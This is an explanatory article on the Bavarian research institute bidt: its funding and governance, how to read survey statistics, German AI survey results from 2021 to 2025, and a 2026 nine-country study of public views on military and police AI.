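# The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt): AI surveys and policy research

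## What the institute is, who funds it and how to read its surveys

The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt, from its German name, Bayerisches Forschungsinstitut für Digitale Transformation) is a public research institute in Munich. It belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, a learned society. The bidt studies how digital technology changes work, public debate, law and government. It funds research at universities across Bavaria and advises Bavarian and federal ministries. Much of its recent work is on artificial intelligence, including a series of surveys on what people in Germany know about AI, how they use it and what they think of it.

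### Origins and money

The bidt grew out of the Munich Center for Internet Research (MCIR), a smaller body that the Academy set up in December 2015. The MCIR studied, among other subjects, how cloud software affects work and who is responsible for a robot that acts on its own, according to the Max Planck Society's *Interdisciplinary impulses for digital transformation*. The federal government was then holding a competition for a German Internet Institute, worth up to 10 million euros a year for five years. A consortium under the Academy reached the last five, as the Bavarian State Government's *Bayern weiter im Rennen um ein Deutsches Internet-Institut* (2016) reported. Berlin won in 2017, and a year later Bavaria founded its own institute, the bidt.

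On 26 June 2018, the state cabinet decided to set up the institute, according to *Akademie erhält digitales Leuchtturmprojekt* (2018), published by the Academy (BAdW). The plan was for the institute to do research, act as a think tank, and foster exchange with politics, business and the public. It absorbed the MCIR and started work that September, according to BAdW's *Neues Akademie-Institut eröffnet* (2018). The bidt held a two-day public opening in July 2019 and gives 2019 as its founding year.

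The Bavarian State Ministry for Science and the Arts provides most of the bidt's funding, according to *Plattformisierung und KI-Nutzung als zentrale Themen* by Hess and Wenninger. Thomas Hess is one of the institute's directors. BAdW's *Bayerisches Forschungsinstitut für Digitale Transformation eröffnet* (2019) reports that at the opening the state promised about 6.2 million euros a year from 2020 and more than 20 permanent posts. These figures were a 2019 plan, not the current budget. The bidt's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), lists 3.4 million euros in project grants for 2024, which is only part of the institute's spending.

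In its first years, the bidt did not spend all its money. It now does, so it has begun to apply for funding elsewhere, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). The federal research ministry funds a study of teams that combine people and AI systems, and the European Union supports a network on "digital humanism", the idea that human needs and values should steer technical change.

### Who decides what it studies

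A Board of Directors runs the institute. Its nine members are professors from Bavarian universities whose fields range from computer science and law to sociology, philosophy and political science. Three of them form an executive committee that prepares strategic decisions. Sabine Pfeiffer, a sociologist of work at Erlangen-Nuremberg, has chaired the board since 1 April 2026. She took over from Alexander Pretschner, a software engineer at the Technical University of Munich, who remains on the board.

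Outsiders advise the directors through several other boards, whose members are listed in the bidt's *Bodies*. The Board of Trustees links the institute to society at large. Its members include senior officials from three Bavarian ministries, one of which is the science ministry that funds the institute. Two members of the state parliament, business and trade union leaders, and a senior figure from each of two national newspapers also sit on it. A Project Advisory Board of Academy members and other scientists comments on the research plans. The directors, rather than either board, select the projects, which matters when judging how independent the research is.

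The bidt's research falls into three areas: government, regulation and infrastructure; communication, society and participation; and economy and labour. It runs two main kinds of project in these areas. Its own researchers carry out the internal projects, each guided by one or two directors. University teams carry out the consortium projects, which span several disciplines and often several Bavarian cities. A result that newspapers credit to "the bidt" may therefore come from its own employees or from a university group that it funds.

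The 2025 round shows how a university team gets such a grant. The bidt published its seventh call for consortium projects on 14 February and had received 64 outlines from almost 200 applicants by the deadline on 6 May. It requested full applications for 11 of these and obtained two reviews of each from experts outside Bavaria. Members of the Board of Directors read both reviews and wrote a summary assessment. They then judged each application on its likely value to science and society, its plans for involving the public and interested groups, and its fit with the three research areas.

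On 11 November the board chose two projects. Startups4State, at the University of Bayreuth, studies how young technology companies and public administration can work together. DemocraGPT, a project of Munich's two large universities, is developing an AI-based training programme for conversations about politics. Both teams had applied for three years of funding. The bidt granted two years and will fund the third only if its own evaluation during the second year is positive.

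Two of the 64 proposals succeeded, a rate of about 3%, and 53 were rejected before outside reviewers saw them. The bidt reports that in a separate 2024 round for AI projects, its directors made the first cut, from 147 outlines to 19. The directors therefore have most of the say over which subjects reach the shortlist, and outside reviewers judge the quality of the proposals on it.

The directors have even more influence over internal projects. For three that began in 2024, they presented ideas to one another, developed them into applications, had reviewers outside Bavaria read them and then voted as a board. The same small group both proposed and approved the projects, and the outside reviews were the main check on it.

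The bidt is small for the amount of work that appears under its name. On 1 December 2025 it had 36 employees: 15 in research, six in communication, five in administration, five in the Think Tank, three in support for young researchers and two in management. During the year it counted 35 internal and external research projects and 217 people across Bavaria in its funding programmes.

Ten of those projects belong to Trust in Co-Creation, a research programme that the bidt began in 2024 after an evaluation advised it to define its profile more clearly. The programme studies the conditions under which people trust generative AI and the things they make with it. Hess and Wenninger distinguish trust that develops while a person works with the system, as when a school class uses AI in a lesson, from trust in the finished product, such as a news article written with the help of AI. Three of the ten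 projects are internal, and seven are at universities elsewhere in Bavaria. Hannah Schmid-Petri, a professor of science communication at Passau and a bidt director, leads the programme.

### Reading the surveys

The bidt's Think Tank department designs and publishes the population surveys. The bidt now calls it Data & Monitoring, though the annual report of March 2026 still used the older name. The department asked people in Germany about AI in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 it extended the work to nine countries. The 2021 and 2025 surveys are editions of the Digitalbarometer, a large study of digital technology in general, while the 2023 and 2024 surveys dealt with generative AI.

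Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. AI is a wider term that also covers spam filters, route planners and software that recognises faces. A person who has never opened a chatbot may use AI in this wider sense every day, so figures for "AI use" and "use of generative AI" measure different things.

Some of the questions touch on regulation, which in Europe mainly means the EU AI Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Based on risk, it bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants, and imposes few or no duties on most of the rest.

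Before comparing two percentages, a reader should check which group each describes. The surveys of 2023 and 2024 represent internet users, while the Digitalbarometer represents the whole population aged 14 and over. For example, if 60% of internet users have tried a chatbot, 5% of the population is offline and nobody offline has tried one, the share in the whole population is 57% (0.95 × 60%). That gap is small, but it can be wide among the very old, more of whom are offline. The group can also change within a single survey. In 2025 the Think Tank measured digital skills across the population but AI skills only among internet users.

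The interview method also affects the results. For the Digitalbarometer of 2025, the Think Tank interviewed 9,044 people, 7,644 of them online and 1,400 by telephone. Online interviews are cheap and allow long questionnaires, but they cannot reach people without internet access, and they usually draw on panels of volunteers. Telephone interviews can reach people who are offline, but people tend to present themselves in a better light to an interviewer than they do online. Part of a difference between an online group and a telephone group may come from this effect.

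No sample matches the population exactly, so researchers weight it by counting some respondents more than others until it has the population's mix of traits such as age and education. For example, a survey of 1,000 people might include 100 who are over 70, although that age group makes up 20% of the population. Each of the 100 older respondents would count as two people, and each of the 900 younger ones as 0.89. If 20% of the older group and 60% of the younger group use generative AI, the raw result is 56% and the weighted result is 52%.

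Weighting corrects the mix of groups, but it cannot make the people inside a group typical of it. If the 100 older respondents joined an online panel because they enjoy computers, counting them twice doubles the influence of their enthusiasm. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because it depends more on a small group of respondents. A standard rule of thumb for measuring this loss is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is 900, so the weighted survey of 1,000 people is about as precise as an unweighted survey of 900.

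Precision here refers to sampling error, the range within which a survey figure may differ from the true one because the researchers asked only a sample. For a percentage the usual formula is

e = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share written as a fraction, n is the number of respondents and e is the error in either direction. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if researchers drew fresh samples again and again, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. For the 52% above, with n at 900, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 900), which is 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. The true share probably lies between about 49% and 55%.

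Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many people. Results for small groups are therefore much less precise than the overall result. A survey of 9,000 people has a sampling error of about one percentage point, but if only 200 of them are students, the error for students is close to seven points.

Changes from one year to the next are less certain than single figures because both surveys have sampling error. The margin of error for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For two separate surveys of 1,000 people each, with shares near 50%, that is about 4.4 points, so a rise of three points could easily be chance.

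All of this assumes that the researchers chose people at random. Volunteers from an online panel are not a random sample, so the formula gives only a rough guide to how much the results would vary. It also leaves out every error that pushes answers in one direction. People who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree, and the survey may miss some groups altogether. Wording can change a result by more than the sampling error does. Many more people will say yes to "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" than to "Do you use it every week?".

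People's answers about themselves can also be inaccurate. This matters most for KI-CompSAT, the questionnaire on AI skills that the Think Tank first used in 2025, because respondents rate their own abilities without being tested. If most people overrate themselves, a larger sample will not correct the error.

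## What the surveys found in Germany, 2021 to 2025

For its four surveys in Germany, the Think Tank hired three different polling firms and changed the minimum age from 14 to 16, then to 18, and back to 14.

| Survey | Interviews | Pollster | Method | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitalbarometer 2021 | 9 August to 13 September 2021 | forsa | Online and telephone | 9,044 people aged 14 and over |
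| Generative AI survey 2023 | 20 July to 4 August 2023 | DCORE | Online | 3,020 internet users aged 16 and over, including 1,008 in full-time work |
| Generative AI survey 2024 | 30 September to 15 October 2024 | Reppublika | Online | 1,500 internet users aged 18 and over, including 768 in work |
| Digitalbarometer 2025 | 22 January to 6 March 2025 | forsa | Online and telephone | 9,031 people aged 14 and over |

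The bidt's publications differ on two of these details, including the number of respondents in 2025. *Ergebnisbericht zum bidt-Digitalbarometer 2025* (Schlude, Harles and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,031, of whom 7,631 were surveyed online and 1,400 by telephone. The bidt's annual report gives 9,044, which is the total for 2021.

The other disagreement is about when the 2023 survey took place. *Prevalence and acceptance of generative AI in Germany and in German workplaces* (Schlude, Schwind and colleagues) gives exact dates in July and August. A year later, *Prevalence of generative AI in private and professional life 2024* (Schlude, Harles and colleagues, 2024) placed it in September and October 2023. The exact dates are more reliable because they come from the survey's own report. The later dates are probably a mistake, since September and October were the months of the 2024 interviews.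 The two generative AI surveys are therefore almost 14 months apart.

### Knowledge, hopes and worries

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, 11% of people said they knew a lot about AI and 70% said they knew a little. By 2025 these shares had risen to 16% and 76%, and 99% had at least heard of AI. Almost a third of people under 30 said they knew a lot, compared with fewer than one in ten of those aged 50 and over.

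Opinions of AI hardly changed between 2021 and 2025. In 2025, 23% of respondents thought its opportunities outweighed its risks, 22% thought the opposite and 50% thought the two were balanced. The 2021 figures were 21%, 22% and 50%. Because forsa ran both surveys in the same way, this is one of the more reliable comparisons over time.

Opinions depended on what the AI was for. In 2021 the bidt and its partner, an institute of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, asked about seven uses. Respondents saw mainly opportunities in detecting and treating disease, and mainly risks in court judgments. No more than 17% wanted AI to decide alone in any of the seven. For six, the most common answer was that AI should make suggestions and a human should decide.

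In the 2023 survey, 18% of internet users saw mainly opportunities and 26% mainly risks, compared with 21% and 20% of internet users in 2021. Schlude and colleagues concluded from this comparison that people had become more aware of the risks. But the 2023 survey asked about generative AI, whereas the 2021 survey had asked about AI. When the Think Tank asked about AI again in 2025, the answers were close to those from 2021, so the 2023 wording may explain much of the difference.

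One group did become more critical. Among people in education (school pupils, students, apprentices and young people doing a year of voluntary service), the share who saw mainly opportunities fell from 38% in 2021 to 25% in 2025, Stürz, Schlude and colleagues (2025) report in *Das bidt-Digitalbarometer 2025*. The share who saw mainly risks rose from 10% to 18%. The samples were small, with 313 and 375 people, but the margins of error for these changes are about seven and five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Lack of experience is also unlikely to explain the changes, since 88% of people in education had used generative AI, compared with 38% of everyone else.

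### Who uses generative AI, and how well

In 2023, 36% of internet users had used generative AI at least once, compared with 35% in 2024. In the 2025 survey, 44% of the whole population had used it, counting everyone offline as a non-user. Stürz and colleagues give 43%, apparently because they kept people who answered "don't know" in the total.

The table shows how much use varied in 2025 and the average self-rated AI skills from KI-CompSAT, on a scale from 0 to 100.

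| Group | Have used generative AI (whole population) | AI skills score (internet users) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44% | 51 |
| Aged 14–29 | 85% | 68 |
| Aged 30–49 | 62% | 57 |
| Aged 50–64 | 30% | 43 |
| Aged 65–79 | 12% | 36 |
| Aged 80 and over | 4% | 33 |
| Lower secondary certificate or none | 16% | 37 |
| Intermediate certificate | 31% | 44 |
| University entrance qualification or higher | 59% | 58 |

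Older Germans are more likely to have left school early. The published figures do not separate age from education, so age may explain some of the gap between education levels.

The figures for use include people who tried a chatbot only once. In 2024 Schlude and colleagues asked users about the previous four weeks, and 43% had used generative AI at least weekly, or about 15% of all internet users (0.43 × 35%). Most users (81%) had tried ChatGPT, the most popular system, while 30% had tried Google's Gemini.

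The Think Tank modelled KI-CompSAT on DigCompSAT, a European Commission questionnaire on general digital skills. The team drew more than 250 components of AI skill from the research literature, condensed them into 60 statements, and tested these on 1,500 internet users in autumn 2024. It then removed unclear and redundant statements and used an algorithm to form every possible set of 11 from the rest. The team kept the sets that covered all six skill areas and had an average and spread similar to those of the full 60, then chose the one with the clearest wording.

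Each answer counts as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. For a statement about ability, these values correspond to not knowing how to do something, being able to do it with help, being able to do it alone, and being able to teach others. The score is the average of the answers, multiplied by 100.

The overall average is 51, but respondents scored much higher on knowing about AI than on being able to use it. The four statements about knowledge, such as knowing that AI can produce convincing fake pictures, average about 63 points. The five about ability, such as phrasing a request to get the result one wants, average about 38. The other two measure attitudes. One is about whether keeping up with AI matters to the respondent, so a skilled person who finds the subject dull loses points.

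The Think Tank left out people who rarely or never go online because it expected them to have few AI skills and feared that many would end the interview early. The score of 33 for people aged 80 and over therefore covers only internet users, and the average for the whole age group is probably lower.

### Generative AI at work

In 2023, about 26% of working internet users had used generative AI for text or program code at work, and in 2024, 25% had used generative AI at work. In 2025, 37% of all working people had done so, including 10% who had used it only once. Use ranged from 24% in retail and wholesale to 55% in a group of industries that includes business, scientific and technical services. It was more common in companies with at least 5,000 employees (45%) than in those with fewer than 20 (34%).

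Employers were slow to set rules. In 2023, 21% of employees who had heard of generative AI said their employer had guidelines for it, and two thirds said there were none. Almost half of those without guidelines wanted them. A year later, the share with guidelines was still about a fifth, while 53% reported none and a quarter did not know. Even among people who used generative AI at work, 42% had no rules.

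Most people who used AI at work found it helpful. In 2023, 64% said it had saved them time and 60% said they could make good use of the results. In 2024, more than 60% agreed with each statement and about one in ten disagreed. Most also said they checked its output (67% in 2023 and 70% in 2024). These are users' own judgments, and nobody measured the time saved or how thorough the checks were. People who expect little from AI are also less likely to try it.

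### Expected job losses

In 2021 the Think Tank asked working people whether digitalisation would make their own tasks redundant within ten years. 24% expected to lose some of their tasks and 1% all of them. When it asked the same question in 2025, the figures were 37% and 2%. Each survey covered more than 4,000 working people, so the 13-point rise in the share expecting to lose some tasks is far too large to be chance.

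The questions in the 2023 and 2024 surveys were about generative AI instead of digitalisation. In 2023, 36% expected it to make some of their tasks redundant and 11% expected it to replace all of them. In 2024 the figures were 39% and 4%. Among employees who had used generative AI at work, 77% expected in 2023 that it would make at least some of their tasks redundant, compared with 36% of those who had not. The users may have learned from experience what the systems can do, but they are also more likely to have office jobs in which AI is useful.

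People worry more about AI's effect on jobs in general than on their own. In 2025, 49% of working people thought generative AI would lead to job losses, but only 8% saw it as a threat to their own career. Another 41% expected it to make their work easier.

### Regulation and the EU AI Act

In 2023, 52% of internet users wanted stricter rules for generative AI, and in 2024, 56% did. Yet in autumn 2024, two months after the EU AI Act came into force, 64% had never heard of it. Many people who wanted stricter rules therefore did not know what rules the EU had just adopted, so the 56% figure does not show that people thought the Act was too weak. Support for stricter regulation was somewhat lower among those who had heard of the Act (52%) than among those who had not (59%).

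The 36% who knew of the Act had mixed opinions of it:

| Statement about the EU AI Act | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It will be hard to put into practice | 53% | 14% |
| It will not keep pace with the technology | 47% | – |
| It places a heavy bureaucratic burden on many companies | 44% | – |
| It will strengthen the protection of personal rights | 44% | – |
| It will make the German economy more competitive | 32% | 18% |
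| It will harm German companies' capacity to innovate | 27% | 29% |

Opinion on innovation was evenly split. About 540 people gave these answers, so each figure has a margin of error of around four percentage points. Most of the Act's requirements did not yet apply, so respondents were judging the law on what they expected it to do.

### Two changes put to the test

Schlude and colleagues compared the 2023 and 2024 surveys and concluded that use of generative AI had hardly changed and that far fewer employees expected to lose all their tasks. The usual formula for sampling error gives a first check on both conclusions.

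Use was 36% in 2023, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, and 35% in 2024, with a margin of 2.4 points. The margin for the difference is √(1.7² + 2.4²), or about 3 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of four points to a rise of two.

The share of employees who expected to lose all their tasks fell seven points, from 11% of 1,008 people to 4% of 768. The margins of error for the two shares are 1.9 and 1.4 points, so the margin for the difference is 2.4 points, well below the actual fall. Even if weighting had halved the effective size of both samples, that margin would be only 3.4 points.

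Besides sampling error, three changes the Think Tank made between the surveys could have affected the results. One was raising the minimum age from 16 to 18, which removed a group that uses generative AI heavily. If 16- and 17-year-olds made up 2% of the 2023 sample and 80% of them had used generative AI, the 2023 figure without them would have been 35.1% instead of 36%, almost exactly the 2024 result. The change in minimum age alone could explain the one-point fall.

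The definition of employees also changed. The 2023 figures cover people in full-time work, while the 2024 report mentions no such limit. This could explain some of the fall from 11% to 4%, but not all of it. Suppose only 60% of the 2024 group worked full time, 11% of them still expected to lose all their tasks, and no part-time worker did. The overall figure would then be 6.6%, still above the 4% in the survey.

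The effect of the new pollster is harder to judge. DCORE and Reppublika interviewed different groups of people, and there is no simple way to calculate how much that matters, but one result suggests it may matter a lot. The share of internet users who had heard of generative AI fell from 81% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, a much larger drop than sampling error can explain. Millions of people are unlikely to have forgotten about generative AI in a year when it was widely covered in the news. The drop more plausibly came from the different sample and a different question, since the 2023 survey named specific uses such as writing texts and making pictures. If these changes can shift awareness by eight points, they could also hide a real rise in use or exaggerate a fall in fear.

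The only clear fall in fear was in the small share of employees who expected to lose all their tasks. The share who expected to lose at least some went from 47% to 43%, a change within the margin of error of 4.7 points. The 11% who expected to lose all their tasks in 2023 is also high compared with the 1% and 2% who gave that answer about digitalisation in 2021 and 2025. It may reflect real alarm in ChatGPT's first year or a peculiarity of that sample, but there is no way to tell which from the surveys.

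### Whether use had levelled off

In *The hype surrounding generative AI is levelling off*, its press release on the 2024 survey, the bidt concluded that the first excitement had passed and that use was no higher than a year before. Its next survey cast doubt on this within four months. By early 2025, 44% of the population had used generative AI. That would be about 48% of internet users, up from 35% in 2024, if 91% of people were online, as in 2021, and slightly less if more were. Use at work was 12 points higher than in 2024.

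Such a large jump in four months is hard to believe. The 2025 survey included teenagers aged 14 to 17, which may account for a percentage point or two, and the rest is probably a mixture of real growth and differences between the samples. Either explanation weakens the 2024 conclusion that use had levelled off, because real growth would contradict it and sample differences that large would mean that comparing two surveys could not establish it.

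Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), a later telephone survey of 1,003 people, also suggests growth. In spring 2026, 58% of people aged 16 and over used AI at least occasionally. Some 15% used it daily and another 19% at least once a week. Bitkom is the association of Germany's digital industry, so many of its members have an interest in the spread of AI. The bidt asked whether people had ever used generative AI, while Bitkom asks whether they use AI at all, for work or privately.

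Bitkom's figures rose from 40% in 2024 to 68% in 2025, then fell to 58% in 2026. The lower 2026 figure does not show a decline, because Bitkom changed the question that year to ask about regular use. Bitkom reports no such change between 2024 and 2025, a period in which the bidt's conclusion would imply little growth.

Wording makes an even larger difference to opinions. In 2025, 74% of Bitkom's respondents saw AI mainly as an opportunity and 23% mainly as a danger (69% and 27% in 2026). The bidt's figures for 2025 were 23% and 22%. The bidt lets people answer that opportunities and risks are in balance, and half of them do, while Bitkom asks them to choose one or the other.

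The best evidence on growth comes from an annual employer survey of about 15,000 workplaces by the Institute for Employment Research, the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) uses this survey and reports that the share of workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. These figures count workplaces, not people, so they cannot be compared with the bidt's percentages. They also do not rule out a pause in 2024, but a nearly fivefold increase in the same survey does not fit the idea that interest had faded.

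### What the authors recommended

Each survey report ends with advice, which the 2025 publications describe as the authors' view, not the institute's. In 2024 Schlude and colleagues called on politicians to explain the AI Act better to the public and companies. Their data support this, since almost two thirds of internet users had never heard of the law.

They also wanted Germany to use whatever freedom the Act leaves to member states to keep up with the technology and spare companies paperwork. In 2025 Schlude and colleagues again asked for an approach with little bureaucracy that is open to innovation but keeps important limits. The surveys give weaker support for this. Among people who knew the Act, 44% saw a heavy burden on companies, which is about 16% of all internet users, while 56% of all internet users wanted stricter rules. The case for less paperwork depends more on the researchers'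 economic judgment than on public opinion, as does their suggestion that tax incentives should steer companies towards AI that raises productivity and away from simply replacing workers.

Training is the only recommendation in all three reports on generative AI. In 2023 the advice to companies was to offer courses and set clear guidelines. By 2025 it was to approach staff with weak digital skills directly and give them time and money for training. Among employees with the weakest skills, 67% said that their employer did not advise them on suitable digital training, compared with 47% of those with the strongest. The proposal for schools and universities was to ban generative AI from some exams, so that students still have to show basic skills, and to use other exams to test how well students work with it.

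## The 2026 survey in nine countries

In early 2026, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each of nine countries for the Think Tank's survey: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Taiwan. The questions covered AI in the military, policing, university study and work, as well as the importance of technology to society and people's digital skills. The bidt planned to publish the results topic by topic over the year. Its earlier international barometer, published in 2023, compared Germany with Austria, Finland, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, with 1,157 to 1,734 online and telephone interviews in each of those six countries.

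*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses the bidt survey's answers on military AI. Andreas Jungherr is a political scientist at the University of Bamberg and the bidt, Antonia Schlude works in the bidt's Think Tank, and Adrian Rauchfleisch teaches at National Taiwan University.

Ipsos recruited internet users aged 18 and over from its own online panel, whose members earn points for completing surveys. Interviews ran from 28 January to 2 March, although only January appears in the paper's main text. Ipsos set quotas for gender, age and region. It removed 1,388 people who rushed through the questions or ticked the same answer down whole lists, and another 241 who failed two of three attention checks.

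### Three explanations for views on military AI

Few people know much about military technology, so Jungherr and colleagues expected them to fall back on opinions they already held. They tested three explanations of which opinions matter:

- **General attitudes to AI.** People may treat military AI as one more use of a technology they know from daily life. Those who expect AI to benefit society should then support it, and those who see risks should oppose it.
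- **Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy.** People may think first of "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval. Those who believe that machines must never decide over life and death should then reject military AI in general.
- **Foreign-policy views.** People may see military AI mainly as a form of military power. "Hawks", who accept the use of force to protect their country, should then support it more than "doves", who prefer restraint.

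The authors also expected more support from people who doubt that international rules keep the peace, and from people who distrust China, Russia and the United States.

The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before the interviews began. Researchers who choose their hypotheses after seeing the data can almost always find something that fits. Preregistration lets readers check for this, and here it shows that two of the results went against the researchers' predictions.

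### How people rated six military uses

Respondents rated how appropriate six uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three of the uses involve lethal force.

| Use of AI | Lethal | Germany | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | 5.33 | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | 5.10 | 4.94 (UK) | 5.47 (China) |
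| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.91 | 4.71 (UK) | 5.52 (China) |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.92 | 4.67 (UK) | 5.41 (China) |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | Yes | 4.80 | 4.45 (UK) | 5.40 (China) |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.15 | 3.89 (UK) | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

The middle of this scale is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5. The only country average below 4 is the British rating of the fully autonomous system. The German rating of that system is just above the middle at 4.15, with a margin of error of about 0.14.

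In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was about half a point in Germany and about a tenth of a point in Taiwan. The fully autonomous system was rated lowest everywhere.

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that support falls as machines take over more of the decision, especially when lives are at stake. The claim about lethal decisions is well supported, but the evidence on non-lethal uses is weaker. The researchers count the drones as autonomous, but respondents were not told that no human was involved and may have imagined a soldier supervising the drones.

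On average, 28.5% of respondents in France chose "cannot assess" for a given use, compared with 6.6% in China. In Germany, about 23% gave no rating, for this or any other reason. People who rated none of the six uses were more likely to be older, female and less educated. They also saw fewer benefits in AI and objected more strongly to lethal autonomy, so the averages in the table probably overstate support.

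For their main analysis, the researchers estimated each person's missing answers from their other answers. They did this 20 times and pooled the results to account for the uncertainty of the estimates. The average across the nine countries is 4.99 among people who rated all six uses and 4.97 with the estimated answers included. The overstatement is therefore small, provided that people who could not judge would have answered like others with similar traits and opinions.

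### What went together with support

The authors averaged each person's six ratings into one score and used a regression to estimate how much the score changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Their multilevel model gives each country its own starting level of support but keeps the effect of each factor the same across countries. It also accounts for age, gender and education. All the factors below use scales from 1 to 7.

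| Factor | Expected effect on support | Change in support per point | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees benefits in AI | Higher | +0.45 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Hawkish views | Higher | +0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Sees risks in AI | Lower | +0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in the international order | Lower | +0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Trust in major powers | Lower | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy | Lower | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 |

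If two people differ only in how much good they expect from AI, with one scoring 3 and the other 6, the model predicts that the second person's support will be 1.35 points higher (3 × 0.45). A three-point difference in hawkishness corresponds to a difference of about half a point in support, and the same difference in opposition to lethal autonomy corresponds to almost none. Together, the factors account for about 39% of the variation in support.

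The near-zero result for opposition in principle depends on averaging six very different uses. When Jungherr and colleagues looked at the fully autonomous system alone, in an analysis they had not preregistered, each extra point of opposition went with 0.13 points less support. Expected benefits still mattered more, with each extra point going with 0.53 points more support. The question also describes a defence system, and they think opposition in principle would have mattered more if they had asked about a weapon built for attack.

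That wording may help explain an odd pattern in the German answers. Germans agreed more strongly than respondents in any other country surveyed that machines should never decide over life and death without human control (6.17 out of 7), yet their average rating of a system that does so was slightly favourable. Some may make an exception for defence. The groups also differ, since 934 Germans answered the question of principle but only 754 rated the system.

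The results for risk and for confidence in the international order contradicted the predictions. The paper offers two explanations for the result on risk. People who find AI dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect rivals to use it. Alternatively, people who think AI is important may rate both its benefits and its risks highly. A more mundane explanation is that some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. That habit would raise the scores for benefits, risks, international order and military AI together, and could explain both unexpected results. It would also inflate the estimated effect of expected benefits, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

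The survey gives little direct evidence for the paper's suggestion that experience with "smart toasters" may shape opinion on military AI more than fear of killer robots does. The questions on benefits covered economic growth, government planning, parties' contact with voters and threats to humanity, but not respondents' own use of AI. Two of these subjects are close to the work of the state, so people who trust the state with technology may be more likely both to expect benefits and to support military AI. The paper makes no causal claims. The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether expecting benefits leads people to support military AI or whether something else, such as trust in government, explains both.

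### Germany's place, and how far the countries compare

Germany's overall score for military AI is 4.83, the third lowest after the United Kingdom (4.61) and Finland (4.79). China's is the highest, at 5.39. The German score has a margin of error of about 0.11, and its differences from the scores of Finland, the United States (4.88) and France (4.97) could be due to chance. Germany is therefore more safely described as one of a group of four countries in the lower half.

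Differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest is between people in the same country. Nearly half of the differences between countries disappear once the model accounts for people's opinions. For example, Germans scored about one point lower than Chinese respondents on the benefits of AI (4.25 against 5.24), which at 0.45 per point corresponds to 0.45 points of support. They were also 1.25 points less hawkish, which corresponds to another 0.21. Together, these amounts slightly exceed the actual gap in support of 0.56 points.

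In Germany, Finland, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. In Germany, each one-point drop in trust was associated with 0.04 points more support, so the most and least trusting Germans would differ by only about a quarter of a point. This analysis was not preregistered either.

Countries can be ranked by their average scores only if the same score means the same thing in each country. Jungherr and colleagues tested this by checking whether people with the same underlying level of support give the same ratings in each country. The overall score failed this test, but the separate scores for lethal and non-lethal uses narrowly passed. The researchers therefore treat the country averages as approximate and rely more on how opinions are related within countries.

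Translation is one possible reason for such differences. The Think Tank wrote the questions in German, and Ipsos translated them into English and from English into the other languages. Linguists who had not done the translation then checked it, but some statements about risk are still stronger in German. German respondents judged whether AI "will" destroy many jobs and whether uncontrolled AI development "will" threaten humanity's existence. In the English version, AI "is likely to" displace jobs and "could" threaten humanity, and the other languages have similarly cautious wording.

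People are less likely to agree with a more strongly worded statement. Germans scored 0.87 and 0.57 points below the British on these two questions, but only 0.29 and 0.17 points below them on the other two questions about risk. Germany had the second-lowest score for perceived risk of the nine countries, after China, and the wording may partly explain this. The effect on the results for military AI is small because risk has little weight in the model.

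Some questions also fit one political system better than another. Chinese respondents had to say whether AI would help parties communicate with voters, although China has no competitive national elections.

A more serious problem in China is censorship. People there may hesitate to criticise the army, the police or government policy in a survey, especially on a panel that already holds their personal details. Chinese respondents gave their own country 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, whereas Americans gave theirs 4.64. The high Chinese score may reflect conviction, caution or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. China's place at the top of the ranking is therefore a poor standard for judging German opinion. Censorship is less of a problem for the finding on expected benefits, which rests on all nine countries.

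The samples also represent different shares of each population, since the survey covered only internet users and more people are offline in China than in Finland. It therefore leaves out more of the Chinese public, particularly older and rural people. Ipsos monitored education but did not set firm quotas for it. In Spain, 32% of respondents had at least a master's degree, compared with 14% in Germany and 6% in China. Differences between national degree systems may explain part of this. Education had almost no link with support for military AI in a model that controlled for other factors, but it could matter more for topics such as digital skills.

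### Policing and the demand for technology

The survey also asked about six police uses of AI: live facial recognition, border surveillance, monitoring public spaces, searching evidence automatically, identifying suspects by combining data, and predicting crime. In June 2026, Jungherr presented these answers alongside those on military AI in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*.

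The order of countries was quite different. The United States had the lowest overall support for police AI, followed by the United Kingdom, France, Finland, Italy and Germany. Only Spain, Taiwan and China had higher support than Germany. People who expected benefits from AI were again much more supportive, and trust in institutions and concern about security also influenced support.

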